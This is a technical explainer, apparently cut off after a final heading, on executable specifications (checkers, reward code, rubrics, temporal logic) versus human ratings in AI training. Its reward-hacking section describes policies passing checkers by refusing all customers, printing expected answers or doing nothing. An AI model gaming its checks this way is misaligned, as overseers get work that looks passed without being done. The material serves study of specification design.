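# Executable specifications instead of ratings as feedback for AI systems

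## Ratings, reward code, checkers and constitutions

In AI training, an executable specification is a statement of what someone wants from a system, written in a form that a computer or a language model can apply to each new output. It is the main alternative to ratings, where people judge particular outputs by scoring them or choosing the better of two. Examples include a test suite that accepts or rejects a program and a formula that turns a robot's speed and posture into a number. The term also loosely covers a page of principles that a language model uses to compare two replies. The overseer is the person or body that decides what behaviour to train towards. Whether the overseer judges outputs or writes down a standard affects what they can ask for, what training costs and how it goes wrong.

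### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a number, called the reward, through its own experience. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition. The system's policy assigns a probability to each action it might take in a given situation. During training, the policy repeatedly produces behaviour, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely, a process that works the same way whatever produces the score.

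In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human scoring prohibitively expensive because reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected human ratings on less than 1% of what the agent did and trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the rest. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. The reward model learned to give each clip a number that would account for those choices, and the policy trained on these numbers.

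The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that the overseer prefers a to b is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives a the value 2 and b the value 1. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72, and the formula predicts that the overseer will choose a 73% of the time. If the overseer chose b, the fitting procedure lowers r(a) and raises r(b) a little. It repeats this over all the comparisons until the recorded choices are as probable as the network can make them. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference in Elo points used to estimate who will win.

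The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A preference label therefore has no zero point and cannot show that both outputs are unacceptable.

A trained reward model also scores new outputs without further human input, by estimating how the overseer would have rated them. It is still not a specification in the sense used here, because nobody wrote down what it should reward.

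### Specifications a computer runs and specifications a model reads

A computer alone can evaluate some specifications. Reward code is a program that reads what the system did and returns a number. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, describe it as code that takes symbolic features of the environment, such as an object's position; where the system sees only pixels, someone has to construct those features first. A checker is a program that returns only accept or reject. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, distinguish checkers that compare a final answer with a reference answer from checkers that execute the output, for example by running a program against unit tests or verifying a mathematical proof in the proof assistant Lean. Formulas in temporal logic state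 what must hold over the course of a run, such as "no refund before a confirmation", and a program can also evaluate these against a log of events.

Adding a checker to training requires few changes. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. A reply earned 10 if the function verified it as correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the model drifting too far from its starting version.

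A specification that runs on a computer is exact, but only about what it contains. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean's core certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement captures the problem its author had in mind.

Other specifications are ordinary prose, which a language model, called a judge model, has to interpret and apply. A constitution is a set of general principles meant for every input, while a rubric is a list of criteria for one task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two as the same object at different levels of generality, with a principle as the smallest unit. A single rubric can mix criteria that a program can check against a known target with criteria that need a reader, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tags each criterion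 as one or the other.

A constitution is executable only in this weaker sense, because a model has to read it, and another model, or the same model with a different prompt, may read it differently. In Constitutional AI, the model's readings become preference labels, which then train a reward model in the usual way. Sean Grove of OpenAI uses the word "executable" for this sort of arrangement in his talk *The New Code* (2025), where a grading model receives a prompt, a response and the written specification, and scores how well the response complies. Grove concedes that prose stays ambiguous, and describes how OpenAI pairs each clause of its specification with difficult test prompts. The talk also gives an example of a clause that failed, since the specification already opposed sycophancy when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to its users.

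People also interpret the same rules differently. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators used the same written rules to judge whether an agent had complied in each of 120 customer-service conversations. They agreed on 65% of the conversations, and on 74% after meeting to settle their criteria. Even the 74% is weak agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect).

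### A refund rule in five forms

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents that serve simulated customers under a shop's or an airline's written rules. In shortened form, the shop's rule on returns allows a refund only if the order's status is "delivered", the customer has explicitly confirmed the details, and the money goes to the original payment method or a gift card already on file.

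For example, a customer might want a refund for a kettle that is still in transit. One agent apologises, asks for confirmation and pays at once (the early refund). Another explains that the customer can't return the kettle until it arrives (the refusal).

**As a score**, the feedback is 3 out of 10 for the early refund and 8 for the refusal. The scores come without reasons, so the 3 might reflect the order status, the tone or the length of the reply, and it is unclear why the refusal lost two points.

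In a preference pair, the overseer marks the refusal as better than the early refund. This holds even less information than the scores, since the label would be the same if both replies were terrible. With enough pairs, a reward model might learn that delivery status matters, provided the set includes cases where status is what differs.

**As a checker.** Five lines cover two of the three conditions:

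```python
def accept(run):
    for refund in run.refunds:
        if refund.status_before != "delivered": return False
        if refund.paid_to not in refund.allowed_accounts: return False
    return True
```

The program fails the early refund and passes the refusal every time, using almost no compute. It doesn't check for confirmation because a customer's "yes" is in the conversation rather than in a database field. A larger gap is that the program never requires a refund, so an agent that ignores every customer gets a perfect record.

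The checker in τ-bench has the same hole. It compares the final database with the one correct final state and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final state is the unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench, had warned that passing might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

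**As a rubric.** A judge model reads the conversation against weighted criteria:

- makes no refund before delivery (weight 5)
- obtains an explicit yes before any refund (weight 3)
- tells the customer what happens next (weight 1)
- invents facts or rules (weight −1)

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a common way to combine such judgements, which is to add the weights of the good properties present and the bad properties absent, then divide by the total weight. The score includes confirmation again, which is a real improvement on the code. But if the early refund was courteous, confirmed and free of invention, it earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 out of 10 even though the payment was forbidden, because nothing in the list makes that breach an automatic fail. The judge also has to decide whether the refusal, which involved no refund, "obtains an explicit yes before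 any refund".

Written as a **principle**, the instruction is "Give customers the refunds they are entitled to, decline the others, and be kind about it." Unlike the checker, this covers customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and it also applies to situations nobody listed. It doesn't state the conditions for a refund or how far the agent may relax them out of kindness.

Im measured how far such forms diverge in practice, on 2,160 conversations from τ-bench's successor. A judge model that read the transcripts gave the same verdict as the database checker 56% of the time, although its own verdict stayed the same on 98% of second readings. In 11 of the 120 conversations with human labels, the agent changed the database when the rules forbade it. The judge passed all 11, both with and without the written rules in its prompt. The strongest judge Im tried passed 6 of them without the rules.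 With the rules, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that were fine.

A one-line rule also caught all 11. It fails a conversation if the agent wrote to the database when the task called for no write, or made no write when the task called for one. This result overstates how well the rule works, because the 11 were defined partly by having an unexpected write. A fairer test uses the 53 conversations where the annotators found the decision to write or not to write wrong. The rule flagged 24 of those, the database checker 40, and the judge between 6 and 9 depending on its input. The rule also requires someone to record in advance whether each task calls for a write, and it cannot distinguish a correct refund from one of the wrong amount.

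### Reward hacking and the two errors of a checker

Reward hacking means earning a high score while failing the intended goal. The intended goal is what the overseer wants, which may differ from what the specification or the reward model scores. For example, a policy that trains on the five-line checker and learns to refuse everybody is reward hacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than a baseline policy. Under this definition, an agent that refuses everyone is hacking only if customers were better off with the earlier agent. The broad sense is more useful for an overseer, who also wants to know when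 a policy achieves a small improvement by cheating.

A checker can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing a wrong output, as when a test harness treats printed text as proof of correctness and accepts a program that merely prints the expected answer. False rejection is failing a right output, as when a string comparison rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses the usual definitions of the two rates, with false acceptances as a share of truly wrong outputs and false rejections as a share of truly right ones. The choice of denominator can change the rate a good deal. In Im's study, the judge wrongly passed an estimated 40% of all conversations, but people found only about 43% of them wrong, so the false acceptance rate on Ray's definition is roughly 92%.

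These errors enter training through the rewards. In GRPO, a popular algorithm, the policy writes several replies to one prompt, and each reply's reward is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the checker gives 1 to replies it accepts and 0 to the rest, and accepts two of eight, one of them by mistake. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct reply and the wrongly accepted one both get +1.73. The other six get −0.58, including any good reply that the checker wrongly rejected.

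Ray argues that false acceptance is the error more closely tied to reward hacking, because it lets the policy collect reward without doing the task. The policy can find such cases from repeated scores, without seeing the checker's code. Using ratings does not avoid the problem, because a reward model also has weak spots. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training to stop the policy from exploiting those weak spots.

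### From hand-written rewards to checkable answers

Early successes of deep reinforcement learning came mostly in domains such as games, where a good reward was already available. Christiano and colleagues observed that nobody knew how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and that a rough attempt tended to produce behaviour that satisfied the formula without doing what its author wanted. Their 2017 method replaced the formula with human comparisons, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Language-model developers adopted the approach, using tens of thousands of labels. In 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles and a model to apply them, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Two years later *Tulu 3* introduced the term "reinforcement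 learning with verifiable rewards" for training on answers that a program can check. The paper acknowledges that others had already done this for mathematics, but its term became standard. After the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach with its R1 model, it became the basis for most open reasoning models. Rubrics have since extended the idea to tasks without a single right answer, though according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this makes training depend strongly on whatever does the checking.

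An overseer who wants to delegate judging has several tasks, in rough order. The first is to choose a form of feedback that suits the goal, since ratings and programs can express different things and no ordinary reward can capture some goals. The next is to write the specification, which may be reward code, written by hand or with a language model's help, or principles and rubrics for a model to apply. Experiments now compare code and checkers directly with preference labels. Code written by a model may do damage when it runs, so it needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Testing should come before training, because training exploits faults in both specifications and ratings. Finally, the overseer uses the results of these steps to decide when to hand over a specification and when to keep rating.

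## Choosing a form: what ratings and programs can each express

Before writing a specification or collecting ratings, an overseer needs to know whether that form of feedback can express the goal. Some goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards. Others depend on qualities that a program cannot measure, so a human or a model must judge them.

### Comparing forms by the orderings they allow

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines exactly what it means for one form to express another. A goal in any form ranks all possible policies in an environment from best to worst, possibly with ties. A form's expressiveness is the set of rankings it can produce. Form X can express form Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can.

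They compare whole rankings of policies because training often stops short of the best policy, so it matters how the goal ranks the imperfect ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best policy but doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

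The standard form in reinforcement learning is a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the latest step: the current state, the action and the next state. A run's total adds these numbers up, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The average total over many runs gives a policy its place in the ranking.

### A goal that no one-step reward can state

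Suppose a shop's agent alternates between serving web customers and phone customers. Every customer has a valid claim, which the agent can pay in cash or store credit. The shop accepts either, as long as the agent pays both groups the same way. In reinforcement learning terms, there are two states and two actions, and the goal is to take the same action in both states.

Let *w* stand for the rewards the engineer sets for web customers and *p* for those for phone customers. Over one customer of each kind, the four possible policies earn:

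| Web customer | Phone customer | Wanted? | Reward per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash | cash | yes | *w*(cash) + *p*(cash) |
| credit | credit | yes | *w*(credit) + *p*(credit) |
| cash | credit | no | *w*(cash) + *p*(credit) |
| credit | cash | no | *w*(credit) + *p*(cash) |

The two wanted rows have the same sum as the two unwanted rows, since each of the four rewards appears once in each pair. If both wanted policies earn the maximum M, the unwanted ones earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the reward ranks all four policies equal. Even if the shop asked only that both wanted policies beat both unwanted ones, by any margin, no reward would work, because the wanted rows would need a larger sum than the unwanted rows. Discounting multiplies the phone rewards by γ and doesn't change the argument.

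Abel and colleagues proved this for the opposite task, where the agent must take a different action in each state. (Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns either task into the other.) Their general reason is that under a one-step reward, whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the policy takes elsewhere. The result holds for every discount, however the actions lead from state to state.

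Such goals are not rare among random ones. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting and checked whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and the share that failed rose as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets are a poor guide to what overseers want, so this share means little in practice. The method of checking, a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, is more useful. It runs in polynomial time but needs a complete model of the environment. The overseer also has to know where the system will run, because a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

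A rule with memory states the shop's goal in one line:

```python
def reward(previous, current):
    return 1 if current == previous else 0
```

A policy that gives every customer cash earns a reward of 1 for each customer after the first, and so does a policy that gives every customer credit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each policy earns a total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A policy that gives web customers cash and phone customers credit switches between the two every time and earns 0.

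An engineer could get the same effect by adding the previous payment to the state, and an ordinary one-step reward would then be enough. The impossibility therefore depends on what the state contains. Adding memory makes the learning problem larger, here from two states to four. Keeping the whole history would double the number of states with every payment, which is one reason Abel and colleagues give for studying rewards without memory.

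Several rewards used together can also pick out the policies that treat web and phone customers alike. Suppose one reward gives +1 for cash to a web customer and −1 for cash to a phone customer, a second gives the reverse, and a policy is acceptable only if neither total is negative. A policy that treats both customers the same way scores 0 on each reward, while one that treats them differently scores −1 on one of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of this kind can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The proof doesn't cover policies that act at random, and an agent that tosses a coin for every customer would pass this test on average.

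*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) re-examines the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues using conditions under which a one-step reward can represent someone's preferences. A one-step reward has to rank what might happen next in the same way whatever came before. The shop's wish breaks that condition because whether the next customer should get cash depends on what the last one got. Nearly everything people mean by consistency, fairness or keeping a promise also breaks it. It seems better to treat the condition as a warning about what to put into the state than as a reason to give up goals like the shop's.

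### Reward machines and temporal logic

Two formal languages describe goals that extend over time. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach a small memory to the reward. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states *u*. At each step a labelling function reports the set σ of relevant events that have just happened, and the machine changes state and pays out accordingly:

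$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t)$$

In the shop, *u* is the last form of payment, δ_u replaces it with the newest one, and δ_r gives a reward of 1 if the two match. The example in *Reward Machines* is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot has the coffee, then moves to a second state, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. A reward based on the robot's position alone would be the same whether the robot arrived with coffee or without it.

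A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot count without limit. It cannot express the rule "Never issue more refunds than there have been deliveries" if deliveries can outnumber refunds by any amount, whereas ordinary reward code could keep a counter. But the training algorithm can use the machine's structure, such as the two stages of the coffee task. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this reduced the experience needed for learning.

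Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a whole run with a formula that is either true or false. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until), and a policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true. The shop's goal becomes "G cash or G credit". The rule against refunds before a confirmation takes more care:

$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{confirmed})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{refund}$$

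The first half means that no refund is allowed until the customer confirms. On its own, it would fail an agent that correctly refuses a refund, because U also requires the confirmation to arrive at some point. The second half fixes this by accepting any run without a refund. Leaving it out is an easy mistake, and tests are needed to show whether overseers can read such formulas well enough to catch it.

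### Seventeen forms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 forms, including one-step rewards, reward machines and LTL, and determined for every ordered pair whether the first can express the second. The forms do not fall into a single order from least to most expressive, because five of them, including reward machines and LTL, can each produce a ranking that the other four cannot.

The difference between linear temporal logic (LTL) and reward machines matters when writing a safety rule such as "never pay a forbidden refund". Suppose an agent breaks this rule for one customer in 1,000. Its chance of a clean record is 37% after 1,000 customers and below 0.005% after 10,000, and it falls to zero over an unlimited run. The agent therefore scores 0 under LTL, while an agent that never breaks the rule scores 1. A reward machine with discounting can't reproduce that jump, because a tiny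 change in the policy changes the score only a little. If each breach carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent's expected total penalty is about 0.1.

LTL can state an absolute prohibition, but it also gives 0 to an agent that breaks the rule with every second customer, so training has no reason to prefer the better of two agents that both break it. LTL has trouble with degrees in general. Each run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so when the environment has no randomness, a single formula can't rank three deterministic policies in strict order. It can't express the preference "refund today, or failing that tomorrow, or failing that never".

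The other three forms in the group of five are more specialised:

- The long-run average of rewards ignores anything that happens only at the start, such as a bad first week.
- A function applied to a policy's expected total can state a threshold, for example "succeed at least half the time, and beyond that I don't care". No scheme that scores individual runs and averages the scores can do this, since it would always favour succeeding more often.
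- A reward with an added term for how the policy spreads its probability over actions can ask for varied behaviour as such.

Some of the 17 forms can express all of these. The most general is a direct ranking of every policy, which can express anything by definition but gives an algorithm nothing it can use to optimise. Another combines many separate rewards through an arbitrary function. To express everything it can, it needs one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 8 rewards for the shop and 100,000 for an environment with 100 states and 10 actions. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no form is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. The claim about optimisation is a judgement, since they proved what each form can express but did not study how hard each is to optimise. Their rankings also cover only policies without memory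 of their own.

### What temporal logic costs in training

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves the difficulty for LTL. Researchers often want a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, in which the overseer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure chance δ. After a finite number of trials, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, in any environment. The paper shows that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. This condition rules out "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the danger zone" but allows "the light is on for two steps."

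Their argument uses two environments that look the same at first. An agent faces two buttons. In one environment the left button leads to the goal with probability *p* and the right button to a dead end with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing happens. In the other environment the buttons are swapped. Until something happens, the agent can only guess. Yet pressing the right button for ever reaches the goal with certainty if the guess is correct, and never reaches it if the guess is wrong. The number of trials N has to satisfy

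$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Keeping the chance of failure to 10% takes 16 trials if *p* is 0.1, about 1,600 if it is 0.001, and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so no fixed number of trials can be guaranteed to be enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of trials needed rose steeply as *p* fell.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem by giving less weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and *p* at one in a million, the correct button is worth about 0.0001, compared with 1 for reaching the goal at once, so choosing the wrong button barely lowers the expected discounted reward. But if an overseer wants the goal reached eventually, however long it takes, the resulting guarantee applies to a different objective from the one they intended.

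The theorem also applies more narrowly than its title suggests. In a customer-service conversation of at most 50 turns, the formula is always settled as true or false by turn 50, so guarantees remain possible. The theorem doesn't apply when a formula is only used to check finished logs.

Later work has looked for ways around the result when runs have no fixed end. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that the guarantee is available whenever, roughly, a long enough stretch of a run determines its score to any desired precision. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) recovers the guarantee for LTL itself if the overseer also supplies a bound on how long a run must last before it reveals its long-term behaviour. If the overseer knows only the smallest probability in the environment,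 a formula in the paper converts it into such a bound, but the bound can be huge. With five states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3 million steps per run.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does not need to be given the smallest probability, but its guarantee is weaker. The algorithm runs in stages, using 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on as its guess for that probability, and reducing its tolerance and failure chance at the same rate. Eventually the guess falls below the true value and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within tolerance is optimal. Because the failure chances have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm returns only optimal policies. However, neither the algorithm nor the overseer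 can determine when that stage has been reached.

Engineers usually translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, combine the automaton with the environment and give a reward for progress. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers the earlier versions with proofs of optimality impractical because they need far too many samples and it is unclear how to set the parameters the proofs rely on.

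### What ratings convey, and what a reward model loses

A person who watches a whole run can prefer consistent treatment without any formalism. The trouble starts when those preferences train a reward model that scores single steps and adds them up. Suppose an overseer gives two labels, both sincere and free of error:

- cash then cash is better than cash then credit
- credit then credit is better than credit then cash

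The first label requires *p*(cash) to be greater than *p*(credit), and the second requires the opposite. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to equal numbers of each makes the two rewards equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance for both comparisons and fails to capture the preference. The overseer would seem to be answering at random to an engineer looking at the fit.

Subramani and colleagues point out that many methods for learning rewards build in this assumption, including the one Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. But people don't seem to rate that way. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work finding that human scores tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not only on its current state. Reward models for language models usually score an entire reply or conversation, so they can detect consistency within it. They can't detect whether the agent treated two customers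 alike in separate conversations, and neither can a checker or judge model that reads one conversation at a time.

Ratings also leave parts of the reward function undetermined, however many the overseer collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that if two reward functions imply the same preferences over runs, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy. For example, doubling all rewards changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Giving the agent a bonus for entering a state and deducting it, with the proper discount, when the agent leaves also changes neither, because the bonus and deduction cancel over a full run.

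Ranking outcomes without saying how much better one is than another can leave out information the agent needs. Suppose an agent can settle a claim at once, with a 50% chance of paying the wrong person, or pass it to a colleague who is slow but always right. The overseer ranks a fast, correct settlement first, a slow, correct one second, and a wrong one last. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Under the first set, settling at once is worth 5 on average and passing the claim on is worth 9, so the agent should pass it on. Under the second, passing it on is worth only 1, so the agent should settle at once. Even error-free comparisons of the three outcomes can't show which set of rewards is correct.

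Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make fewer mistakes when the gap between two rewards is larger, so the frequency of mistakes can be used to estimate the gap. This works only if people's mistakes follow the formula. The overseer could instead compare the gamble directly with the colleague, or write the numbers down.

Preferences also give no information about steps that cannot occur in the training environment, so the learned reward for those steps is arbitrary. A written rule still applies to cases without examples, though it may give the wrong result.

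### How much a comparison can tell

Even where ratings determine the goal, they convey it slowly. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. To pick one rule out of K candidates, an overseer who answers wrongly with probability *e* needs at least about

$$n \ge \frac{\log_2 K}{1 - H(e)}, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

comparisons, where H(e) is the information lost to errors. For 1,000 candidates the numerator is 9.97, so error-free answers must number at least 10. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, H is 0.81, each answer carries only 0.19 bits, and the minimum rises to about 53.

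Both figures assume that every pair splits the remaining candidates evenly. Real pairs seldom do, since two ordinary replies may differ only in ways unrelated to the rule, such as tone and length. If 95% of the candidates predict the same answer to each comparison, even an error-free answer carries only 0.29 bits on average, and identifying one rule among 1,000 takes at least about 35 comparisons. A score on a ten-point scale can carry more, up to 3.3 bits, so three scores could in principle be enough.

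An overseer who knows the rule can state it in a few words. At the pace of the backflip experiment, an hour of labelling yields 720 to 1,200 comparisons. Each gives at most one bit, so the hour yields at most 1,200 bits, the size of 150 characters of plain text. This somewhat overstates the advantage of writing, because the overseer in that experiment had no 150-character rule that would have produced a backflip. Rating requires only that people recognise good behaviour.

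### What code cannot measure

A program can score only what its inputs describe. Reward machines and LTL make this dependence explicit because both need a labelling function that identifies which events have happened. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for training on LTL formulas, notes that work on LTL typically assumes this function exists. The function is a database lookup for "the order is delivered", but nobody knows how to write one for "the robot moves naturally" or "the joke is funny".

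An engineer can replace naturalness with measurable proxies, such as low energy use and a symmetrical gait. These are guesses about what makes movement look natural, and a policy may satisfy them while limping in some new way. A person watching a clip can judge whether the movement looks natural without making such guesses. A specification can also miss relevant features when the goal is simpler, as experiments that compare code with preference labels on the same task can show. Written principles and rubrics can cover qualities like naturalness, but the result depends on how the judge model interprets words like "funny".

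Trade-offs cause a related difficulty, because the quantities may all be measurable while their relative weights are unknown. Abel and colleagues quote an example from earlier work about a household robot, for which someone would have to set one penalty for scuffing a wall and another for dropping a clean fork. Most people couldn't name either number, but they could say which of two evenings of the robot's housework they preferred, and enough such answers would imply a ratio between the penalties.

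### A rule for choosing

A workable rule is to split the goal into parts and express each part in the simplest form that can state it. If a program can observe everything a part refers to, the overseer should write code, and otherwise use ratings or a judge model. A one-step reward is enough for behaviour that can be judged from a single step. If the order of events matters, the code needs memory, in the form of a reward machine or a temporal formula over the log. Absolute prohibitions belong in a checker, ideally with a separate graded signal that distinguishes rare breaches from constant ones during training. Matters of degree require numbers, which can be estimated from comparisons if nobody can state them directly.

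The shop's five-line checker already covers the delivery status and the destination of the money. Checking the confirmation requires the temporal formula and a model that detects from the conversation whether the customer said yes. Checking equal treatment requires a record kept across customers. That leaves kindness, for which the shop can collect ratings or write a principle for a judge model to apply.

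## Writing reward code, by hand and with a language model

A reward function that matches the goal exactly is often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so an untrained policy may never receive a reward to learn from. Engineers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called shaping, and adjust the numbers until training works. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

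### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, write a reward for a very small task. An agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

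Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants still shaped the reward.

The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked how well it did on the real goal. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% were valid, so more than half of these experts submitted a reward that did not correctly specify the task, even though it is simple enough to describe in three sentences.

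One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being only hungry was tolerable (0.3), being only thirsty was worse (−0.35), and being both was worst (−1). With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on most steps and −1 when it is thirsty, about one step in eleven, which averages about 0.18 per step. An agent that sets out for the food has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty. Even a successful trip averages only about 0.13 per step, because the agent gets about 2.7 on the way there, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps.

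Most participants (83%), like this one, judged how good each condition was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm its author used. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one participant's discarded reward, a standard agent spent 138,092 training steps without hunger, compared with 1,031 with the submitted reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, changing nothing else. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation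 of 0.07.

The percentages come from one toy task and an hour's work, so they are weak evidence of how often professionals fail. But the researchers could find these errors only because the grid was small enough to compute the best policy. Nobody can compute it in a realistic environment, and an invalid reward may be mistaken for a training problem.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 published papers on self-driving and corresponded with some of their authors. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a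 pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues found worse faults by comparing the total reward for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the trip with the crash the higher total.

The other two needed a finer test, which asks how reliable driving has to be before the reward prefers it to staying parked. If a successful trip is worth *S*, a crash *C* and staying parked *P*, the reward is indifferent when the probability of success *p* satisfies

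$$pS + (1-p)C = P$$

With values of 100, −10 and 0, *p* is 1/11, so driving scores higher on average than not driving even if nine trips in ten end in a crash. The crash penalty would have to be about 100 million for driving to score higher only when fewer than one trip in a million ends in a crash. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would score higher than not driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

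Engineers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, because an early policy that still drives badly and is penalized heavily for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This requires the engineer to write down the true reward separately from any changes made to help training, and none of the eight shaped rewards they studied most closely had this separation.

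### Treating written code as evidence

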